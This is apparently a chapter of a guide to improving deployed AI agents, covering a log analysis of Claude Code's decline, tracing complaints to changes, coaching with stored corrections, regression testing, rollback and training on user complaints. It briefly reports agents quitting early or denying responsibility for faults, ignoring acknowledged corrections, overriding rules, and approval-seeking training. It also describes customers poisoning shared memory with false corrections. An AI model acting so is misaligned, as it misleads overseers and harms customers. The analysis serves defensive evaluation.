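The analysis covers 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning from January 30 to April 1, 2026. It measures how the agent worked, not whether the code was correct.

| Measure | January 30 to February 12 | February 13 to March 7 | March 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
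| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These figures suggest that the agent was doing less research before it changed code. The analysis attributes this to shorter reasoning, and estimates that its typical length had fallen by about 67% by late February. It also argues that the decline coincided with Anthropic starting to hide the model's reasoning. The hidden share rose from 1.5% to 100% between March 5 and March 12.

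Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News that the update hid the reasoning without reducing it, and that the analysis was probably affected because the stored logs lacked the hidden reasoning. This can't explain the fall in late February, when the logs still contained all the visible reasoning. Cherny pointed to two other changes to explain that fall: "adaptive thinking", which from February 9 let the model decide how long to reason, and the lower default effort, which he dated to March 3.

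The dates only partly fit Anthropic's later explanation. The number of files read per edit had already fallen by more than half before the default effort changed. The idle-session bug began in the last week of the data, and the length limits came two weeks after the data ended. Anthropic's three causes therefore can't account for the decline in February, although InfoQ concludes that the reported symptoms align closely with them.

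Adaptive thinking fits the February dates better, although Anthropic doesn't list it among the causes. But a user called noxa, who claimed to have written the report, replied to Cherny that the problem persisted with adaptive thinking disabled and effort at its maximum. If noxa used those settings throughout, neither of Cherny's two changes explains the decline.

The user's work had changed too. According to benvanik, he ran one to three agent sessions at a time in February, and five to ten or more across 10 projects in early March. An agent might read fewer files per edit because the projects or tasks were different. Requests to the model probably rose much less from February to March than the 80-fold stated in the report, because the February count is probably incomplete. The report counts only 1,498 requests for all of February, but its percentages imply about 16,000 tool calls between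 January 30 and February 12.

A script that stopped the agent from quitting early or denying responsibility for faults intervened 173 times after March 8 and never before. But the user wrote the script in response to this behavior, so there may have been no earlier interventions only because the script didn't exist yet.

The analysis is therefore good evidence that the agent behaved differently in these sessions, but weak evidence of the cause. A better test would give the agent the same tasks and starting code, repeat each task several times, and change only one setting.

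### Matching complaints to changes

A developer with all the logs and the full list of changes can trace complaints to their cause better than an outside user can. The general method is to split the complaints by date, version, platform and feature, compare the pattern with the list of changes, and then remove the suspected changes one at a time.

When the shop splits complaints into groups, it should compare rates, because large groups produce more complaints. If it gets 60 complaints about 60,000 website sessions and 40 about 10,000 app sessions, the app's rate is four times the website's. Splitting complaints into too many groups can produce false patterns. If the shop makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. The shop should check whether a pattern holds in new sessions before acting on it.

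A detailed complaint can rule out several causes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who said that Claude Code had been sloppy for two weeks even though he had set effort to the maximum. The lower default would not have affected him because he chose the setting himself, and Anthropic introduced the length limits only after the article appeared on April 14. If he wrote shortly before that date, most of his two weeks fell within the period of the idle-session bug. An engineer could check this by looking for sessions that he left for more than an hour and then resumed.

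To make such comparisons, a team needs a complete record of changes with exact times. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists Claude Code's public releases by version and date. On April 17, for example, Anthropic changed how the command-line program starts, and on April 18 it fixed a crash in a permission window. Both dates fall within the four days when the length limits were in force, so a user whose results got worse on April 17 could easily have blamed the wrong change.

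Besides software releases, the record should include changes to the prompt, model, default settings, tools and traffic routing, even routine ones, and any experiments that affect only some users. Complaints about Claude rose sharply on August 29, 2025, the day of the traffic change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two because the change seemed ordinary.

Once the team has a shortlist of suspect changes, it can test each one by reverting it. Suppose the shop's refund errors increase after a release that included a new model, rewritten instructions and a new format for the refund tool's output. An engineer takes 100 sessions with confirmed errors and replays them, using recorded tool outputs in the format each test requires.

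| Version used for the replay | Sessions that fail again |
|---|---|
| New release, unchanged | 60 |
| New release with the old model | 57 |
| New release with the old instructions | 55 |
| New release with the old tool format | 14 |

The tool format is the likely cause. Comparing against the unchanged release is essential because the engineer chose sessions that had failed, and some of those failures were partly due to chance. Without that comparison, an engineer who restored only the old instructions would see 45 of the 100 sessions succeed and might wrongly credit the instructions for those successes.

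Removing one change at a time can mislead the engineer when changes interact. Anthropic says its length limits hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. If two changes cause an error only together, removing either one will fix it, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the other is harmless. If each change can cause the error on its own, removing one may appear to do nothing. The engineer can tell these cases apart by also adding each change separately to the old version. If the unchanged old version now fails as often as the new one, the cause is probably something outside the release, such as a supplier's tool, the shop's data or a server.

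## Coaching an agent from reviewed conversations, and checking the result

Engineers can remove the cause of an error when it is in a tool, a prompt or a server. But an agent can have working tools and accurate documents and still handle a particular situation badly. Coaching lets someone who isn't an engineer correct this. The harness stores a reviewer's written correction and adds it to the model's input when a similar situation comes up.

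Coaching doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). So the agent behaves differently only if the harness finds the right correction and the model follows it, and either step can fail.

### One correction from start to finish

*Coaching tools*, documentation from Ada, a company that sells customer-service agents, describes how to coach an agent. In one example, a correction has the agent confirm whether the customer is in the US or Canada before it answers a question about shipping policy.

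Suppose the hypothetical online shop uses this product. Delivery takes three days in the US and eight in Canada, and the agent has told a customer in Toronto to expect her order in three days. The shop's reviewer would correct this as follows:

1. Open the conversation and select the faulty message. If the agent had instead searched the wrong article, the reviewer would select that reasoning step.
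2. State when the correction applies. The agent suggests a situation in a field labeled "When replying to". If it suggests "questions about shipping", the reviewer should narrow this to "questions about delivery times or costs before ordering", because a customer who is tracking a parcel has already given an address.
3. Choose what the agent should do and write the correction, in up to 500 characters: "Ask whether the customer is in the US or Canada before giving a delivery time or cost, unless they have already said."
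4. Save the correction to the agent's memory and try it in a test conversation. If the result is wrong, edit the correction and test again.
5. Look through later conversations in which the agent used the correction, which the software lists.
6. Where the agent used it wrongly, respond to the prompt "Should this coaching have been applied here?" For example, the reviewer would say no if the agent asked for the country after a customer had written "I'm in Toronto". The agent uses these responses to adjust when it applies the correction.

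In an older version of Ada's *Coaching tools*, reviewers could test corrections to messages before saving them. They clicked "Validate" to see how the agent would have replied in the original conversation, and saved the correction only when satisfied. Reviewers can also tell the agent to use a particular article, run a tool, follow a set process or pass the customer to a human, but in that version they had to save these corrections before testing them.

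Ada's *Best practices* gives the example of an agent that hands customers to a human whenever they might need a replacement card. The reviewer points the agent to the article on reshipping cards, so that it can explain the policy without a human. This works only if the article exists, because reviewers can't coach a knowledge search that returned nothing. If no article gave Canadian delivery times, someone at the shop would have to write one. ThoughtSpot's *Coaching Spotter*, the documentation for an agent that answers questions about company data, similarly tells customers to fix unclear column names and descriptions before they coach.

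The reviewer can use precision and recall to measure how well the agent judges when to use a correction, as with an LLM judge. Suppose the shipping correction is relevant to 2,000 sessions a month, and the agent uses it in 2,500 sessions, 1,500 of which are relevant. The precision is 60% (1,500 of 2,500) and the recall is 75% (1,500 of 2,000). Ada's list would help the reviewer find the 1,000 wrong uses, but it leaves out the 500 sessions in which the agent should have used the correction and didn't. The reviewer would have to look for those in other conversations about delivery.

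Ada says that its coaching page does not yet include figures on the impact of coaching. The shop could measure the impact itself by withholding the correction from a random half of the relevant sessions, then comparing how many customers in each half got the wrong delivery time.

### Weekly reviews at Asymbl

Salesforce's *Your AI Agent Needs a Performance Review. Here’s How to Give One* describes coaching at Asymbl, a company that employs about 170 people and runs about 200 agents. Its sales agent, Teddy, reads emails from potential customers, judges whether the senders are a good fit and tries to arrange meetings with salespeople. Every week, sales staff review Teddy's emails line by line and coach it on tone, empathy and when to steer someone toward a salesperson. Another agent, Polly, answers employees' questions about matters such as benefits. Reviewers check each week whether it gave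 the right answer and whether its tone, clarity and judgment suited the situation.

When an agent misses a goal, a manager studies the failed session and edits the script that controls how the agent reasons and acts. Ada's product, by contrast, applies a saved correction only in similar situations. An edit to a script can affect every session, so it needs wider testing.

A third agent, Bradley, oversees about 50 others that prepare a weekly briefing for Asymbl's chief executive, Brandon Metcalf. One week, the briefing contained no new data analysis. Metcalf says he had to review Bradley's performance to prevent a repeat, but Asymbl also arranged for people and other agents to check the data, analysis and styling before the briefing reaches him. Those checks could catch the same mistake even if the feedback didn't change Bradley's behavior.

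Nancy Xu, who manages AI products at Salesforce, argues that experts need to coach agents because users are there to get work done, not to teach. In her example, an agent is about to transfer a sensitive conversation to a human. Some companies want it to ask the customer first, others want an immediate transfer, and an outsider can't tell which is right. Her argument fits NVIDIA's experience that most thumbs-down ratings came without a reason. But users know some things that experts don't, such as whether a refund has arrived, so the shop needs feedback from both.

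Ada and Salesforce both sell the products they describe, and neither account includes a controlled comparison of an agent with and without coaching. Salesforce reports Asymbl's own estimates that its agents had a "productivity impact" of $5 million in 2025 and that Teddy has produced a return of 3,789%. Even if these figures are accurate, they measure the value of having the agents, not how much the weekly reviews added.

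It is also unclear how much reviewing is enough. Gorgias, which sells customer-service software to online shops, recommends at least an hour a week. At five minutes per session, that covers about 50 of the shop's 100,000 monthly sessions, so the shop would have to choose carefully which ones to review.

### Research on stored corrections

Researchers have tested similar systems in controlled experiments, mostly with simulated users. In an early example, *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) gave GPT-3 a memory of user corrections. When asked for a word similar to "good", GPT-3 misinterpreted the request as one for a similar-sounding word and answered "wood". The user explained that "similar to" meant "with similar meaning", and the system stored the explanation with the question. When someone later asked for a word similar to "surprised", the system found the stored question and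 added its explanation to the prompt, and GPT-3 answered "amazed".

On a set of such word questions, GPT-3 interpreted the request correctly 37% of the time without a memory and 98% of the time with one. The gains were smaller on moral judgments, where accuracy rose from 48% to 60% in one test and from 34% to 45% in another. Moral situations that call for the same correction can look very different. For example, faking a timesheet and lying to one's parents about being at a party both involve lying to authority, but their descriptions share few words.

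*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) studies the opposite problem, in which a model applies a correction where it doesn't belong. The researchers wrote or generated 100 pieces of feedback, each of which applied only in some contexts. One was to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone. They tested this kind of feedback on requests it covered, similar requests it didn't cover (such as a question about C++ libraries), and unrelated requests (such as one about the Haitian revolution).

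With the feedback in the prompt, Mistral 7B's adherence on relevant requests rose by 0.68, where 1 is the maximum. But its behavior also changed by 0.50 on requests the feedback didn't cover, even though the prompt told it to apply the feedback selectively. Asking the model to reason first about whether the feedback applied cut the unwanted change to 0.25, but also cut the gain on relevant requests to 0.40. Mistral 7B is small and old, so current models may do better.

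Newer models still often fail to follow corrections they have received. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected corrections from one person's sessions with coding agents, such as an instruction to clean up temporary files before finishing. It then tested six models on 19 new tasks, with 29 checks of whether the models followed these corrections.

| What the agent received | Checks passed |
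|---|---|
| No past corrections | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories found by Mem0, a general memory tool | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with stated conditions, plus checks during the task | 70.1% |

Selecting the relevant rules made almost no difference, so having too many rules to read was not the agent's main problem. In some failures, the agent acknowledged the correction or repeated it in its plan but didn't carry it out. In others, it treated the correction as less important than finishing the task.

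Zhou and colleagues' own system turns corrections into rules with conditions, checks the agent's work against them and asks for revisions. In a larger test with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol still broke at least one preference in 39.2% of rounds with this system, compared with 81.5% with the best rival system and 100% without a memory. Its task scores barely changed.

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested whether corrections help agents complete tasks. An agent tried each of 97 banking tasks four times with a simulated customer. After a failed attempt, it received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule in the form "when this happens, do that". It could search these rules on later attempts.

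Across all four attempts, Mistral Large's success rate was 17.0% with a memory and 6.4% without one. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 39.7% and 24.8%. Success rates on the first attempt were about equal with and without a memory, which suggests that the stored rules caused the difference. But learning was unreliable. When Mistral Large succeeded at a task, it succeeded again on the next attempt only 65% of the time.

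These results probably overstate what the shop could expect. The agent faced the same 97 tasks each time, although the customer's wording varied, and the corrections were always right. In addition, Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system. They note that the experiment doesn't measure how well the agent would handle new types of task.

In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) tested whether corrections to an agent's work on one company carried over to questions about another. In 71 such scenarios, the agent met 10% of the weighted criteria without a memory, 55% with a simple search of past logs and 95% with their full system, which rewrites corrections as short commands. The same team built the system and the test, so an independent test might give a lower score.

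### How corrections go wrong

The easiest mistake is to make a correction too broad, so a correction has to state when it applies as well as what to change. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must find people aged "at least 18" in a database but searches for ages above 18, which leaves out 18-year-olds. The correction "include the age given" would fix this search but break a later one for people "above 18".

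A broad correction can make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory. In one of Vahdat and Vaezipoor's scenarios, the agent with no memory passed every time, but three of the four earlier versions of their system failed every time.

A correction that is too narrow doesn't apply in some cases where it should. If the shop's reviewer wrote "when a customer in Toronto asks about delivery", the agent would still give a customer in Vancouver the wrong answer. Ada recommends writing a separate correction for each specific scenario. This makes each correction easier to test but leaves the shop with more of them to maintain.

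Some corrections are hard for the harness to find because they don't resemble the requests they apply to. Vahdat and Vaezipoor point out that a rule to write "USD" next to amounts isn't similar in meaning to a question about a particular company. The shop should put such a rule in the agent's general instructions, where Ada recommends putting anything that applies to every conversation.

Other corrections shouldn't last beyond the conversation. A customer who writes "keep it short, I'm on a train" is not asking for short replies next month. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system for agents that keeps corrections out of long-term storage if they matter only to the current task.

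Reviewers may also contradict each other. One tells the shop's agent to offer store credit first, and another tells it to offer a card refund first. In Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system, a new rule replaces an older one from the same person. When people disagree, the system gives priority to the rule of whoever is making the request, then to the rule with the most corrections behind it, and otherwise uses neither. This works well for an assistant whose users have different tastes but poorly for a refund policy, because two mistaken reviewers would outvote one who had read the policy. The shop should make one person responsible for each policy, including settling conflicts about it.

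A reviewer can also be wrong. Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days, but a reviewer believes the limit is 14 and corrects the agent accordingly. If 600 customers a month ask to return something between day 15 and day 30, the agent could wrongly refuse all of them. Tablan and colleagues tell their agent to follow the company's documents when a remembered lesson conflicts with them. This would prevent the error if the agent found the returns policy and obeyed it. The shop could also require reviewers to link each correction to the policy behind it, which would help it find the corrections that need updating when the policy changes.

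Users may also give false corrections on purpose. Madaan and colleagues assumed that no user would give hostile feedback, but warned that this was unlikely to hold in practice. If customers could write to a memory shared by all sessions, one could tell the shop's agent that every late parcel earns a full refund. A reviewer should therefore check customers' corrections before they enter the shared memory.

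As corrections accumulate, the right one becomes harder for the harness to find. In Vahdat and Vaezipoor's scenarios with 50 and 100 corrections, the simple search scored 0% and the full system scored 100%. When there are many corrections, putting them all in the prompt isn't a good alternative. When Madaan and colleagues filled GPT-3's prompt with as many recent corrections as would fit, it interpreted 80% of the word questions correctly instead of 98%, at about three times the cost.

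Conflicts also become harder to spot. With 200 corrections there are 19,900 possible pairs, too many for a person to compare, although most pairs concern unrelated situations. The shop can reduce the number of pairs by removing corrections the agent no longer needs. For general instructions, Ada recommends switching off an old instruction, running a typical conversation, and deleting the instruction if the agent still behaves well. The same test would work for a coached correction, but the shop should run several conversations because one is weak evidence.

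### How far an agent resembles an employee

Salesforce advises companies to treat agents like employees, with job descriptions and performance reviews. The comparison helps organize the work, because agents and employees both need someone to define good performance, regularly examine real examples and know the business well enough to judge them. Both can also agree with a correction and then fail to follow it.

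The comparison is less helpful for deciding what to write. A good manager explains the reason for a rule so that an employee can handle cases the rule didn't anticipate. When Vahdat and Vaezipoor added a one-sentence reason to each rule, compliance stayed the same or fell slightly on every model they tested, because the model sometimes used the reason to justify overriding the rule. Their test may not credit sensible overrides, so this doesn't prove that reasons are useless. But the shop should try a plain command first and keep the reason in its own records for other reviewers.

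A manager can also rely on an employee to fill in obvious exceptions. An employee told to ask for the customer's country would know to skip the question after reading "I'm in Toronto". An agent might not, so the reviewer has to state the exception and test it. An employee who is wrongly told that the return period is 14 days might also reply that the website says 30, while a coached agent may simply store the mistake. Some systems are more cautious. Zhou and colleagues' system, for instance, doesn't activate a rule whose meaning is unclear.

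A single correction can change the agent's behavior in every relevant session at once, whereas a manager would have to train each employee. A mistaken correction spreads just as quickly. Corrections can also help a different model. Mistral Large succeeded at 28.9% of Tablan and colleagues' banking tasks when it read rules written by Claude Sonnet 5, more than when it read its own.

The biggest practical difference between coaching an agent and coaching an employee is that the shop can run the same conversation with and without a correction, and delete the correction if it doesn't help. This lets the shop check whether the coaching worked instead of assuming it did, as a manager might after a good conversation with an employee.

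Some rules are too important to leave to coaching. If the agent must check a customer's identity before issuing a refund, the harness should block the refund tool until the check is complete. Kathy Baxter, an AI architect at Salesforce, recommends concentrating checks on tasks with high error rates, subjective judgments and irreversible actions.

### Testing a correction before release

The same tests apply to a coached correction, a rewritten prompt and a repaired tool. AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* advises developers to test prompt and configuration changes offline before deploying them. It warns against letting a running agent change its own behavior in response to feedback, because the feedback may be wrong and a bad update would affect every user.

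Ada's current procedure doesn't fully follow this advice. The agent starts to consider a correction once the reviewer saves it, so a customer could encounter it before the reviewer has finished testing. Testing in a separate copy of the agent, if the shop has one, would avoid this.

The simplest test is to replay the original conversation from just before the error, with and without the correction, using the recorded tool outputs. For tasks that change data, both runs must also start from the same data. *COUNTERMEM* tests each corrected database search from the same database state as the original, and can save the correction only if the result improves.

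A replay becomes less realistic as it goes on. If the agent now asks the customer for her country, her next recorded message won't answer the question. The reviewer can either judge only the agent's first new message or have another model play the customer. Simulated customers allow longer tests, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that simulations can't capture how varied and unpredictable real people are.

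A successful replay shows only that the correction works in one conversation. The shop also needs tests for the situations around it, such as these:

| Customer's message | Should the agent ask for the country? | What the test covers |
|---|---|---|
| "How long does delivery take?" | Yes | The original error |
| "What would you charge to send me a rug?" | Yes | The same need in different words |
| "I'm in Toronto. When would a lamp arrive?" | No | A stated exception |
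| "Where is order 48213?" | No | A similar topic outside the scope |
| "Can I return a lamp?" | No | An unrelated request |

Once the correction passes, the shop should keep these messages as regression tests and add a test for each new error it confirms. For refunds, the test should check the payment record as well as the agent's reply.

One run of each test isn't enough, because the agent's output varies. An agent that handles a case correctly 90% of the time has only a 66% chance of getting it right four times in a row. The shop has to decide how reliable the agent needs to be. Asking an unnecessary question once in 10 conversations may be tolerable, but revealing another customer's address that often would not be.

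Tests built only from past failures can't show whether a new correction has broken something that used to work, because the old version already fails them. The shop therefore needs stored successes as well. AWS recommends comparing the agent's behavior with "golden-path examples", which show how a task should go. Vahdat and Vaezipoor recommend comparing an agent that has a memory with one that has none, across all kinds of cases and not only those the memory is meant to improve.

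Automated checks also need to be tested. To test a check, Zhou and colleagues' system generates examples in which the agent follows a rule, breaks it, or faces a situation the rule doesn't cover. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the intended labels. The system activates the check only if the two sets of labels match and the check gives the expected result on every example.

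### Comparing versions

The shop should run the old and new versions on the same cases and check which results changed. Suppose the old version passes 170 of 200 stored cases and the new one passes 178, which looks like a modest improvement.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 164 | 6 |
| Old version fails | 14 | 16 |

The new version fixed 14 cases but broke 6. Someone should read those 6 before release, because 6 wrong refunds could matter more than 14 better-worded replies. The net gain could also be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the 20 changed results would split at least this unevenly about 12% of the time. The shop could repeat the runs or add more cases, although detecting a small difference may take thousands of sessions.

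The shop also has to keep everything else the same during the comparison. If reviewers add corrections to the new version's memory during the test, nobody can tell which correction caused a change. Zhou and colleagues froze their agents' memories before measuring results. The shop can do the same by saving a numbered copy of the memory and recording the number in each trace.

A new model needs a new comparison even if the corrections haven't changed. Tablan and colleagues found that one model could benefit from another's rules, but Vahdat and Vaezipoor warn that the best way to present a correction to one model may not work for another.

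### Releasing a change in stages and reversing it

Offline tests can't cover everything customers will ask, so the next step is a staged release, which sends a small share of traffic to the new version first. AWS recommends doing this after offline validation.

Suppose a faulty change would raise the shop's error rate from 4% to 8%, and the shop takes three days to notice, handling about 10,000 sessions in that time. There would be about 400 extra sessions with errors if every customer got the change, but only about 20 if 5% of sessions got it.

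The shop should choose the 5% at random and compare them with sessions on the old version from the same days. Comparing them with last week's sessions could be misleading, because a sale or a late supplier might have changed what customers asked about. The shop should also keep each customer on one version, since someone who returned the next day might otherwise get contradictory answers.

A small first stage limits the harm but makes rare errors harder to see, because the 500 sessions from those three days will probably not include a fault that affects one session in 1,000. The shop might therefore move from 5% of sessions to 25% and then to all of them, checking the results for longer when the change affects refunds or personal data. It should keep reviewing sessions after the full release.

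The systems that collect feedback can also fail. If the thumbs-down button stopped working on the day of a release, complaints would fall and the new version would look like a success. AWS advises companies to track how much feedback they collect and to set alarms for failures in the process.

Rollback means returning to the previous version when a change causes harm. The shop should decide in advance what would trigger a rollback, such as a single disclosure of another customer's address or a clear rise in wrong refunds. Otherwise, the team may spend days debating whether the complaints are normal.

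To roll back quickly, the shop must keep the old model setting, instructions, tool formats and memory together. Restoring only the instructions could leave the agent with corrections written for a tool that has since changed. The provider may also withdraw the old model.

Deleting a single bad correction is usually better than restoring an earlier version of the whole memory, which would also remove every good correction reviewers saved since. The shop should then rerun its regression tests, because reviewers may have written later corrections to work around the bad one. For example, if a reviewer had told the agent to apologize for the 14-day return limit, the agent might keep mentioning that limit after the bad correction was deleted.

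Rollback stops new errors but doesn't repair old ones. Customers whom the agent wrongly refused would still believe they couldn't return their purchases. If the traces record which corrections the agent used, the shop can find those customers and offer them the returns they were entitled to.

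## Training on user feedback, and how approval can mislead

Unlike coaching, which only changes what the model reads, training on feedback changes the model's weights. The lesson can then affect every session without the harness first having to find a stored correction, but developers can't later delete a single bad lesson from the weights. Training also makes an agent better at whatever its developer rewards. If that is winning users' approval, the agent may become more accurate or only more pleasing.

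### From feedback to training data

One way developers can train on feedback is to treat it as a score, making the model more likely to give replies that users liked and less likely to give replies they disliked. A method called KTO does this using only a good or bad label for each reply, which thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons can supply.

The other way is to use the content of a complaint to write a better reply. The developer can then train the model to imitate the new reply (supervised fine-tuning) or to prefer it to the original. The second option needs a preference pair, which is a better and a worse answer to the same request. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method for training on such pairs.

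Suppose the customer who returned a lamp to the online shop writes, "You said you'd paid my refund, but it's still waiting for approval." If the shop only penalizes the original reply, the model learns to avoid it but not what to say instead. It might start telling customers it can't discuss refunds. If the shop trains on the original reply, "We have paid your $40 refund", paired with the correction, "Your $40 refund is waiting for approval", the model also learns what a good answer looks like.

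Ratings are particularly crude for agents because one rating covers a whole run. The lamp case involved five model calls, and the error began in one of them. Penalizing the run would also discourage the correct order lookup. Over many sessions this partly evens out, since successful runs contain correct lookups too, but a shop with a few hundred ratings can't count on that. Correcting only the faulty step avoids the problem, but someone has to find that step first.

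### Whether complaints improve a model

Researchers disagree about how much users' complaints help. Liu and colleagues, who annotated the LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat conversations, also trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on feedback from those collections. They compared four kinds of training data:

- **Ratings only:** the original replies, labeled good or bad according to the user's reaction, for training with KTO.
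- **Random requests:** new answers that a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote to randomly chosen requests.
- **Requests that drew complaints:** new answers by GPT-4o-mini, which saw the request but not the complaint.
- **Complaints used:** new answers by GPT-4o-mini, which saw the request, the original reply and the complaint.

Each set of new answers came from 20,000 conversations. The researchers tested the models on the 80 short two-part questions in MTBench and on 500 longer, harder ones from WildBench. GPT-4 graded the answers. The table shows the results of training on WildChat, with higher scores being better.

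| Training data | Vicuna, MTBench | Mistral, MTBench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Ratings only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Complaints used | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints gave the best scores on MTBench. On WildBench, it did worse than ignoring them and left Vicuna with a lower score than before training. Training on LMSYS-Chat-1M gave a similar result on WildBench, but on MTBench only Vicuna benefited from the complaints. Most of Mistral's improvement seems to come from copying a stronger model, because training on its answers to random requests produced large gains without any feedback.

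Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's questions already state clearly what the user wants. A model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely. Bad labels may also have affected the rating-only results, because the researchers used an imprecise detector to find praise and complaints.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in 2026 that the feedback is useful and the graders fail to recognize it. They tested whether feedback helps a model revise a particular answer, with no further training. First, they took 500 difficult requests with answers from OpenAI's o3 model and had another model insert four kinds of mistake into the answers, making 2,000 faulty versions. In one example, a database command to delete inactive users became a command to delete all users. That model also wrote short complaints like those a user might send.

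A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised each answer twice, once with the complaint and once without. A judge given the complaint checked whether each revision addressed it. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations, after screening out complaints that wouldn't apply to other users.

Finally, they selected the decisive cases, in which only the revision made with feedback dealt with the complaint. They showed a judge both revisions, but not the complaint, and asked which was better.

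| Test | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback | Judge preferred the resolved answer in decisive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted mistakes, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% of 205 |
| Inserted mistakes, small model | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% of 574 |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% | 34.0% of 215 |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% | 54.0% of 274 |

(For the small model and inserted mistakes, the paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9% instead of the figures in its tables.)

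With real complaints, the judge chose the large model's unresolved answer in 62.8% of the decisive cases and rated 3.3% of all cases as ties. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think style influenced its choices. Revisions made with feedback more often changed facts or logic, while those made without it more often changed tone or formatting.

Judges were also less accurate on mistakes that they would have struggled to fix. When Gemini 3 Flash compared the small model's revisions, it chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had fixed the same mistake without help, but 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback.

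The results on real complaints are much less certain than the percentages make them look. When people checked whether a revision had resolved the issue, their agreement with the judge had a kappa of 0.81 on inserted mistakes but only 0.24 on 63 real cases. Both the rise from 70% to 89% and the choice of decisive cases depend on this measure. The inserted mistakes are better evidence of a grading problem, and on those the judge still failed to prefer the large model's corrected answer 45% of the time.

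The measure also favors revisions made with feedback, because it checks whether a revision did what the complaint asked, and only one of the two revisers had seen the complaint. If a customer wrongly insisted that the shop accepts returns for 60 days, a revision that agreed with the customer would count as resolving the issue.

Liu and colleagues had already tested the effect of showing the grader the complaint. GPT-4o-mini answered requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M in two ways, using the complaint or starting from scratch, and a reward model, which is trained to score answers, compared the results. It scored the answer that used the complaint higher 19% of the time when it was given only the original request, and 48% of the time when it was also given the complaint. Hiding the complaint therefore accounts for most of the apparent harm, but even when the grader was given the complaint, using it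 did no better than writing a new answer from scratch.

The two studies' results are partly compatible because they tested different things. A complaint can help a model fix the answer in question without helping it respond to other requests. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their result to hold for training, but they didn't test this. They also removed complaints that concerned only one user. Liu and colleagues didn't, and training on those complaints may have caused some of the harm on WildBench. An experiment that trained on screened complaints and had people grade the answers would help resolve the disagreement.

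The most practical result for the shop may be that more specific complaints helped the models more. On inserted mistakes, a complaint that explained how to fix the answer raised the large model's success rate by about 9 percentage points and the small model's by about 32. Naming the problem without a fix added about 6 and 17 points. Saying only that the answer was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys, added about 3 and 10. A shop that wants material for corrections should therefore follow each thumbs-down by asking the user what went wrong.

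### Sorting complaints before training

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, try to separate useful complaints from noise before training on them. Their system, UNO, works as follows:

1. A model extracts rules from what users wrote after a reply, and discards sessions without useful feedback. If a user complains that a news story about a scientific paper is too technical and ignores its social impact, the rules might be to use accessible language and to emphasize the effects on the real world.
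2. The model revises its original answer to follow the rules. The two answers form a preference pair.
3. Software groups sessions that have similar requests and similar rules.
4. The model guesses the rules for each request without seeing the user's feedback. UNO scores the distance between the guessed and actual rules from 0 to 1 and averages it for each group.
5. If a group's average is no higher than 0.45, UNO trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to answer that kind of request. It keeps the adapter only if an LLM judge prefers its answers to the original model's often enough.
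6. For the remaining groups, UNO trains a critic that predicts what users would complain about. The model drafts an answer, the critic comments on it, and the model revises the draft.

When a new request arrives, UNO uses the adapter or critic for the most similar group. If no group is similar enough, the original model answers without either.

The fourth step deals with a problem that can't be solved entirely automatically. A complaint that the model could have predicted probably reflects a standard it has already learned. A surprising complaint may contain new information or may be wrong, and the model can't reliably distinguish the two. A customer might tell the agent that the shop's courier no longer delivers on Saturdays. UNO would treat this cautiously, although it could be the kind of fact that only users can supply. Someone at the shop could check by calling the courier.

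Wang and colleagues tested UNO on MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated users and four types of task. UNO raised the normalized scores of two models, Qwen3-8B and phi-4, by 0.8 to 6.1 points. Training each model on the same preference data without UNO's sorting did worse than no training in 10 of 16 comparisons. On tasks with long inputs and short outputs, phi-4 scored 46.5 before training, 32.6 after ordinary DPO and 52.6 with UNO.

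The researchers also tried finding relevant rules and adding them to Qwen3-8B's prompt, which resembles coaching without a human reviewer. This lowered the score on both types of task they tested. Rules that a model writes from one person's complaint may be a poor guide to someone else's request, even when the requests look alike.

These gains are modest and came under favorable conditions. The simulated users reacted to the model that UNO was training, whereas real logs often come from an older version. UNO also had the highest win rate on real WildChat conversations between users and other models, but a reward model chose the winners, and such models may have the same biases that Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe. MemoryBench defines its tasks by the length of their input and output, so it is weak evidence of how well UNO would teach an agent to issue refunds.

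### Pioneer Agent's four stages

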